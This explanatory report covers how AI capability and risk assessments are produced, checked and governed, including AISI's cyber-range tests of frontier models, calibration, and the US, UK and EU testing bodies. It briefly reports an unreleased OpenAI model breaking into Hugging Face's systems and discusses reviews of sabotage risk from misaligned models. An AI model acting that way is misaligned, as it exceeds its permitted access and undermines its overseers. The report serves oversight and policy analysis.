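# AI capability and risk assessments: who produces them, and whether legislative review improves them

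## What is an AI capability or risk assessment, and what would it mean to review one?

An AI capability assessment is a written judgement about what an AI model can do. A risk assessment also judges how likely the model is to contribute to serious harm, and how bad that harm would be. Developers, contracted evaluators, government institutes and intelligence agencies all write these assessments. The people who must decide whether to release a model, restrict it or prepare for its misuse seldom have the time or access to study it themselves, so they rely on these assessments.

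AI capability and risk assessments are based mostly on evaluations. An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that someone runs on a model to get a result, such as a success rate of 30%. An assessment is what someone concludes from that result and from whatever else they know. The field uses these terms loosely. For example, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation itself as a kind of "empirical assessment". The distinction matters because someone who checks an assessment may be checking a number or an inference, and these go wrong in different ways.

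### From test to decision

To test an AI model and act on the result, people choose the tasks, elicit the model's ability, score the result, compare it with a threshold, judge the risk, decide whether to release the model, and publish the findings. One example, used throughout, is an April 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI set Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the American developer Anthropic, to attack a simulated company network.

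Nobody can measure dangerousness directly, so testers pick tasks that stand in for it. A common choice in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained puzzle in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI moved away from adapting public puzzles because they are too simple and unrealistic and represent a defender's monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). It now also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose weaknesses experts have arranged into a chain. The range in the April test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The range begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, and nobody defends it, because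 its designers chose to study only part of a real attack.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. It covers the instructions they write, the tools they supply and the computing they allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range's original set-up as a fairly standard agent with a common set of hacking tools. An agent is software that lets the model reason, issue commands and read the results. For Mythos Preview, AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Performance was still rising at that limit, so more computing would probably have produced a higher score.

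Such a result is therefore a lower bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the same point about developers' own tests, since a developer cannot know what others will later get its model to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version. How much elicitation effort is enough depends on which attackers are of concern, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for listing its techniques without linking them to the effort a real attacker would make.

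Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Even simple counts like these involve decisions, such as what qualifies as a step and whether to lead with the completions or the average. Scorers also make mistakes. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety judgements. In the one for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected older results on a different cyber benchmark because its grading had marked successful submissions as wrong.

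A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer or government says it will act. AISI compared Mythos Preview with earlier models, not with a threshold. Anthropic has thresholds in a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threat models it assessed under that policy concerned chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, so no threshold applied to the cyber score.

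Even when a developer has set a threshold, deciding whether a model has crossed it can take considerable judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that compresses two years of research progress into one. The company estimated that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. It nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, mainly because its staff, who used the model daily, did not find it close to replacing research scientists and engineers. The company also attributed the speed-up to human research, but admitted that this attribution was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. On novel biological weapons, Anthropic conceded that under "a very literal reading" of its threshold many models already gave significant help, and said it would probably revise the wording.

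Whether a capability becomes a risk depends on who will have access, whether the safeguards hold, and how well the targets defend themselves. Anthropic judged overall that catastrophic risks remained low. It acknowledged that this involved judgement calls, because the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests and the company was relying on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. A single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination.

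Anthropic then withheld the model from general release and gave it to a few partners for defensive work. The policy's thresholds did not require this, according to a footnote in the card. The company attributed the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. So the most consequential decision about Mythos Preview rested on evidence outside the formal thresholds, and AISI's range seems to have provided supporting evidence at most. A developer can also combine release with restriction. In June 2026 Anthropic issued a successor in two forms, one for general use with extra safeguards and one for trusted partners without them.

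Finally, whoever publishes a result chooses how to describe it. AISI published its own account of the test. Anthropic's card describes what is evidently the same result without naming the tester, and puts the human effort at "over 10 hours", where AISI estimated 20. The two figures are compatible, but someone who read only the card would think the task was smaller.

### What the April result established

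AISI drew the narrow conclusion that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. No model had finished the range before, and one completed run is enough to prove that it can be done.

The test established much less about how often the model would succeed. If the ten attempts were independent, a score of 3 out of 10 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%. This uncertainty hardly matters to an attacker who can try again, but it would matter a good deal to anyone ranking Mythos Preview against a model that scored 4.

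AISI said it could not be sure about well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders or defensive tools and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control environment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure was weak evidence about industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

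Sceptics thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is some evidence against the more dramatic predictions but little against AISI's conclusion, because Mythos Preview did what AISI recorded, and a few months without catastrophe may reflect safeguards, slow attackers or luck.

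New results in December 2026 resolved part of the uncertainty about defended networks, though for different models. AISI had built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. The range had automated protection but still no human or AI team to respond to an intrusion, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

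### Three kinds of accuracy

An assessment can be right or wrong in at least three respects.

A measurement is accurate if the test correctly records what the model could do under the stated conditions. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error in the Zero Energy test gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra did succeed in 12 of 12 runs, but those runs tested something slightly different from what AISI had set out to measure.

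Forecast accuracy is whether a predicted trend held. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times and the second nearly 6 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, which is fair, although it also says it tracks the rate to help governments prepare. It did predict that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts, and it was wrong.

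A verdict is accurate if the model was on the side of the threshold that the assessor claimed. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI places both Astra models at the "critical" cyber level of its own safety framework. The Zero Energy results are consistent with that verdict, but they come from a small simulated network and cannot settle it.

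A tester who understates a model's score may still reach the right verdict if the true score is on the same side of the threshold. A tester may also score every run correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because the tasks were a poor proxy for the danger.

### Misses, false alarms and calibration

A verdict can be wrong by judging a dangerous model safe (a miss) or a safe model dangerous (a false alarm). An assessor who states probabilities is well calibrated if the things she calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

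Suppose an assessor looks at 100 models. She gives 80 of them a 5% chance of being dangerous and the other 20 a 60% chance, and she calls a model dangerous when the chance is above 50%. Later, 4 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 turn out to be dangerous.

| | Dangerous in fact | Safe in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Judged dangerous | 12 | 8 (false alarms) |
| Judged safe | 4 (misses) | 76 |

Her probabilities were perfectly calibrated, since 4 is 5% of 80 and 12 is 60% of 20. She still missed a quarter of the 16 dangerous models and raised false alarms over nearly a tenth of the 84 safe ones. A colleague who gave every model a 16% chance would be just as well calibrated, but his forecasts would not distinguish the dangerous models from the safe ones.

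The assessor could avoid all misses by calling every model dangerous, but she would then raise 84 false alarms. Where she should set the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which no test can measure. If elected representatives have a natural claim to a say in any part of an assessment, it is probably in setting this threshold.

Misses sometimes come to light when harm occurs, but false alarms tend to stay hidden because a model that its developer keeps off the market has little chance to prove harmless. Nobody can check the calibration of an author who gives no probabilities. Anthropic, for example, called one category of weapons risk "very low but not negligible", a description that almost any later event would fit.

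### What a legislature could do

Legislative review can mean any of four acts, and they bear on different steps between test and decision.

A legislature commissions an assessment when it orders the work and sets the question. Had Parliament commissioned the April test, it could have changed the tasks by asking for a defended network. Receiving an assessment only requires the authors to send it. This can improve accuracy only indirectly, if authors take more care when they expect readers, but it may help legislators act in time. When a legislature examines an assessment, its members or staff question the authors, hear other experts and perhaps obtain the underlying data. They might have asked AISI why it stopped at 100 million tokens while performance was still rising, or why it made ten attempts rather than fifty. When a legislature approves an assessment, it votes to accept or reject it,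 sometimes with the power to change the text. In Anthropic's case, legislators would have voted on whether catastrophic risks "remain low".

Reviewing an assessment's method also differs from reviewing its conclusion. A reviewer of the method checks whether the tasks, elicitation, scoring and reasoning could support that kind of conclusion, and need not decide whether the conclusion is right. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to verify AI companies' claims and evaluate their practices against standards. They would let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not exert undue influence on its conclusions. Legislators could observe a similar distinction, although it may blur in practice because a member who dislikes a conclusion has every reason to look for faults in the method.

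Reviewing an assessment's method is difficult even for specialists. The National Cyber Security Centre checked the design of Zero Energy and found no complete route to the target, according to a summary that Diario TI cites, but the models found one. AISI's checks missed the configuration error. Legislators would usually have less expertise and less time with the system than either body.

Delay is a drawback too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and AISI's April finding on Cooling Tower held for about a month. An assessment is useful if it reaches decision-makers while they can still act, addresses the question they face and states how sure its authors are. A slow review could make a document more accurate but less useful. The question is therefore which of the four acts, if any, makes assessments more accurate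 in their measurements, forecasts or verdicts, or more useful to those who depend on them.

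## Who commissions AI assessments, who writes them, and who decides what is published?

Before an assessment reaches a legislature, someone has chosen its question, paid for the tests, arranged access to the model and settled the wording. The developer often did much of this, even when an outside body ran the tests. Several governments now employ people who can test advanced models well, but these testers mostly see what developers agree to show them, and outside the European Union hardly anyone has to act on their findings.

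| Producer | Who asks for the work | Who pays | Access to the model | Who controls the text | Must anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The developer; EU and South Korean law also require some testing | The developer | Complete | The developer | Mostly under the developer's own policy |
| Contracted evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Usually the developer | Developers or donors | Whatever the developer grants | Depends on the agreement | No |
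| UK AISI | The British government | The British government | Whatever developers agree to | AISI for its own reports, developers for their system cards | No |
| CAISSI, the US testing centre (formerly CAISI) | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Congress, plus a federal loan | Whatever developers agree to | The administration | No |
| EU AI Office | EU law | The EU | The Office can demand it | The European Commission | Yes, the Office can enforce the law against developers |
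| The US president's science and technology council | The president | The federal government | No testing role of its own | The council drafts, for the president | No |

### Developers and self-assessment

A developer that assesses its own model decides what to test, pays for the work and has complete access to the model, including versions it never releases. It also edits the text and usually decides how to act on the findings. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company can lose a product if the assessment finds danger. But no outsider can follow a model through training or question the engineers who built it, so a well-run internal assessment may rest on better evidence than anyone else's.

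Lawmakers have mostly left this arrangement alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no leading developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources for a fixed set of terms. They kept the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills that dealt specifically with general-purpose AI, and recorded what each section required, who it applied to and how binding it was. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

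The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Ninety of these, about two-thirds, provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. Only six are binding law, and only two of those require the company that built the model to test it: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. In their abstract, the researchers mention such a duty only in the EU, so they may regard the Korean article as borderline. Even the EU does not require the developer to bring in an outside tester.

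Schwab and colleagues counted what documents provide for, not what companies do, so the 90 provisions do not show that developers assess two-thirds of all models themselves. The total includes bills that no legislature has passed, and slightly more of the provisions apply to organisations that deploy AI systems (43) than to the providers that supply them (40). Because the researchers made one record per section, governments that write long guidance with many sections count for more, and the Australian state of New South Wales alone contributed thirteen provisions. The researchers chose the sample rather than drawing it at random. It excludes the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, as well as defence and national security everywhere.

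Counting binding laws may also understate the pressure on companies in some countries. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Still, developers have so few binding duties that different counting rules would probably also show a scarcity.

The study also found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the assessor to share its findings with a named authority. Nearly half of the risk assessment provisions place the duty on a public authority, for which sharing matters less. Under most of the others, a developer or deployer could carry out the assessment without showing it to anyone.

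### Contracted evaluators and the need for access

Developers also invite outside evaluators to test their models, including METR and Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Some evaluators charge the developer and others rely on donations, but all of them need the developer's permission to test a model before release. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, yet their companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations.

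In September 2026, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House and agreed to work with "independent auditors" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

Adan and colleagues define independence strictly. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the computing provider. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. An evaluator who may publish freely but could lose access next month meets only part of this definition.

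Dependence on a developer can affect an evaluator's findings even when everyone is honest. If thorough elicitation needs three weeks and the developer allows one, the score will probably understate the model's ability, making the evaluator more likely to miss a dangerous capability. An evaluator who can only send the model text and read its replies cannot check its internal workings for problems.

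Dependence can also tempt evaluators to be less candid, because those who hope to test the next model have a reason to phrase bad results gently or avoid the most awkward questions. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued that academics who depend on the industry's resources feel this pressure even when nobody censors them.

There is reasonable evidence that evaluators can do less when they depend on others. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. When African researchers designed the tests but outsiders controlled the computing or the models, the researchers had partial independence at most. The two projects with high independence, one Ugandan and one South African, controlled both the design and the resources. No project documented access to a model before its release, so the findings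 came too late to affect the decision to release it. Adan and colleagues concede that twelve cases show a pattern, not a statistical result, and that the link follows partly from how they define independence.

In three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the July 2025 exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network. Kenya's institute had helped design tasks but, as far as the records show, had not run any models. The people best placed to notice the scoring errors had the least control over the scoring tools, although the records cannot show that this caused the errors.

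There is much less evidence that evaluators soften their conclusions to keep access. A direct test would have a dependent evaluator and an independent one examine the same model, which Adan and colleagues did not attempt. There is also some evidence against it, because developers do publish some unwelcome findings by outsiders. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. But a vulnerability that the company has since fixed is not very embarrassing, and readers of a system card cannot tell what the company left out.

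### UK AISI

Governments have found it easier to set up testing bodies than to require developers to use them. In Schwab and colleagues' study, 23 of the 136 provisions create institutes, test programmes or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to undergo a test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, rated 24 countries and likewise found most better prepared in institutions than in evaluation and verification.

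AISI is the strongest example of this approach. The British government funds it and sets its task. The institute tests what models can do, how much they help a human user with dangerous work, and whether their safeguards hold. It has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot make a company change a model.

The institute is large by the standards of the field. The AP puts AISI's budget at about eight times the American centre's, counting only the centre's regular $10 million a year. Transformer puts it at almost six times the centre's, mainly because it also counts half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. Both ratios imply that AISI receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

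AISI appears to have used these resources to gain influence. Transformer, which argues for a stronger American centre, says AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other agencies overlook. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

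This influence depends on developers' goodwill. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could stop submitting models, and the institute could not legally compel it to resume. The state would still pay the institute's staff, which gives it more protection than a contracted evaluator has. But AISI answers to the government, which might also prefer a mild report if it wants investment from AI companies.

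### The EU AI Office

Eleven jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the power to act on its findings. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Office can supervise models already on the market, and the Commission can request access to a model and evaluate it itself. The Commission can fine developers that don't comply.

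The Office's legal powers seem well ahead of its capacity to test. The Commission has committed to funding an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Adan and colleagues classify the Office's role in the joint exercises as running tests that others had designed. The most detailed European rules on assessing these models are in a Code of Practice that binds only the companies that signed it. For now the Office probably has to start from what developers report about themselves.

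The Office may also hesitate to use its powers. Schwab and colleagues discuss policy writer Anton Leicht's view that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcing it against leading developers is politically fragile. If he is right, the Office may in practice be closer to the position of Britain's AISI than the law suggests. The Office's power to fine would still matter to a developer deciding whether to refuse a request, since AISI has no such power.

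### CAISI, now CAISSI

The American centre has had three names in under three years. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office.

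On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would replace the institute, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. CAISI stayed within NIST and continued to test models. The department told it to work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments. The same small office therefore assesses American models and helps defend their makers' interests abroad.

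In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he lost the post within days. Accounts differ on who made the decision and whether he had properly started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also says that the White House intervened, four days into his tenure. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

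His replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks", but the post was still vacant in early November.

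The centre became less visible over the same months. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask about the missing leader and the missing publications. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company therefore probably wanted some outside testing, although it is easier to welcome a tester whose findings are not binding.

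Neither developers nor other parts of the federal government are legally required to heed the centre. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a framework for vetting advanced models for national-security risks. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the order, notes that participation is voluntary for companies and that the final version cut the period before release from 90 days to 30.

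The government's decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models is a good test of the centre's influence, because it depended on the sort of question the centre exists to answer. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little effect. It attributes the decision to a contest among people close to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and the former AI adviser David Sacks. This is one publication's reconstruction of private discussions, but it fits with how little formal authority the centre has.

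The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name reflects an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of super intelligence. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports directly to the president and his chief of staff.

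In November the AP reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics think this arrangement threatens the centre's independence because the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or bioweapons and could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees the appointment of security officials to the Super Intelligence Force as part of a wider effort to treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. The AP reports no case of officials changing a finding.

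Others expect that being closer to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos and Fable decision supports the first expectation somewhat, because the people who made it were in or near the White House and the centre was not among them. The case for more money is weaker, because the centre's regular $10 million comes from Congress, and the White House could only lobby for an increase. At mid-year, a House spending ceiling kept one bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, from authorising more than $20 million for the centre. The bill would also write the centre into law, making it harder for a president to abolish. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million.

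The critics are probably right about the danger but date its start too late. The AP calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the department answers to the president. Months before anyone reported the new arrangement, the White House had by most accounts removed one director, and the administration had stopped publication. The centre may gain influence but become less candid if officials listen to it more closely and its staff learn which findings are welcome. The informality is also a problem for later reviewers, because a request made in conversation may leave no record of who wanted a sentence changed.

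### The president's science and technology council

Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the White House told the AP. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued when he established the council, provides for up to 24 members from industry, academia and government. It names the president's assistant for science and technology and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as co-chairs. The council gives the president advice and evidence-based recommendations, which he does not have to follow.

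The council is an advisory body and does not test models, so its report will presumably draw on results from developers, outside evaluators and government agencies. Any bias in those results could carry over into the report, where readers would find it harder to spot. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's first AI adviser until he stepped down, now sits on the council. Members from industry may know things about the technology that officials do not, but some may also be judging risks created by companies in which they have a stake. The report will therefore be much easier to trust if the council publishes its evidence along with its conclusions.

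## How are developers' assessments drafted, checked and revised?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, employees test the model and draft the assessment, other employees criticise it, and the chief executive has a large part in the final decision. Outsiders usually see the text late, if at all, before publication. Both companies publish their procedures, so readers can follow an assessment from first draft to later correction. But these procedures describe what the companies promise to do, and are only weak evidence of what happens inside them.

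### Drafting and approval at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a periodic risk report, which argues how large the risks from its models are and why. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal models that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

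Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can overrule objections but cannot easily claim they never saw them. They approve the report and decide what the company may do with the models.

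They send the report, the feedback and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved the report. The trust is a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves, however, if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead with a model is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway and its own adds little to the total risk. This extra check seems sensible, because a company can use its rivals' low standards to excuse almost any risk.

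Anthropic employees outside the drafting team can also object, and at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report. Until July, the company had promised that version to all staff with regular clearance, but as the company grew, it decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

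Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report's conclusions only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it can avoid a compulsory review by finding that its models fall short, unless the trust asks for one, as it has been able to do since April 2026.

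When a full review happens, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already approved the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the report goes to the board. It describes the practice as an experiment.

### Drafting and approval at OpenAI

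Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

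If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways serious harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision.

The group is in a weak position to insist on anything, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The main internal check on the chief executive is the board, which can reverse decisions and whose Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also an employee, but he shares the power to approve a risk report.

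OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier in a model's life. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any advanced training run that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, like those aviation and nuclear engineers write. A developer writing one has to show that the risk is low, which takes more than running tests that find nothing. OpenAI concedes that it may struggle to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

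By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group's role in these reviews is uncertain.

### What readers of the public version miss

Both companies remove material before they publish. Anthropic's non-exhaustive list of grounds covers legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise results where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety, but contains no promise to acknowledge what it has removed.

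A marked redaction is much better than an unmarked one, because the reader knows that evidence is missing. She still cannot judge whether that evidence would have changed her mind, but a reviewer who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions can tell her.

### METR's review of the sabotage risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work in this way several times. These reviews usually covered sabotage risk, the chance that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe.

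Anthropic first tried the format in October 2025, as practice for obligations it might later take on. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the models it had deployed that summer was very low but not fully negligible. Two of their colleagues who had not written the report published their own review of it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge the redactions as well as the argument. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

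The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The policy then in force required a formal argument about misalignment for any model that crossed a certain research threshold. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised a sabotage report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one and released the public version on 10 February.

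METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, dated 11 February, along with other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's case and redactions, then assesses whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. METR thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that the report needed more analysis in some places.

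Anthropic sent METR a revised text on 3 March, and METR reviewed that as well. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March, with an appendix on how they differed. It expected the public report to match the revised text in content, though not necessarily word for word, and would publish another review if the public version differed in ways that affected METR's opinions. In May, METR (2026) similarly published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report.

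METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is probably the best evidence so far that outside review can change a developer's text. Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, and METR made public what it expected to see in the new version. But Anthropic had issued the system card for Opus 4.6 before it published the sabotage report, and METR's reviews came out a month after the report. They could improve the document and perhaps the next one, but they came too late to inform the public about the decision to release the model. METR was also reviewing an argument, and while a reader can catch a bad inference, she may have to rerun the test to catch a bad measurement.

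Outside testers play a narrower role in a system card, usually supplying a result that the developer then describes. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, AISI evidently contributed the result of its simulated network attack, which Anthropic described in its own words without naming the tester. Readers could compare the two accounts only because AISI also published its own.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. One of them, Apollo Research, agreed that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

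### Correction after release

Developers revise both their results and the rules by which they judge them. In the documented cases, the developer itself usually noticed the problem.

The grading error that Anthropic found and corrected in the Mythos Preview card had made earlier models look weaker than they were. A reader with only the published scores could hardly have spotted it, because the error was in how Anthropic had graded individual attempts.

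In 2024, after the first year of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy, arguably without making a required change to the text. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

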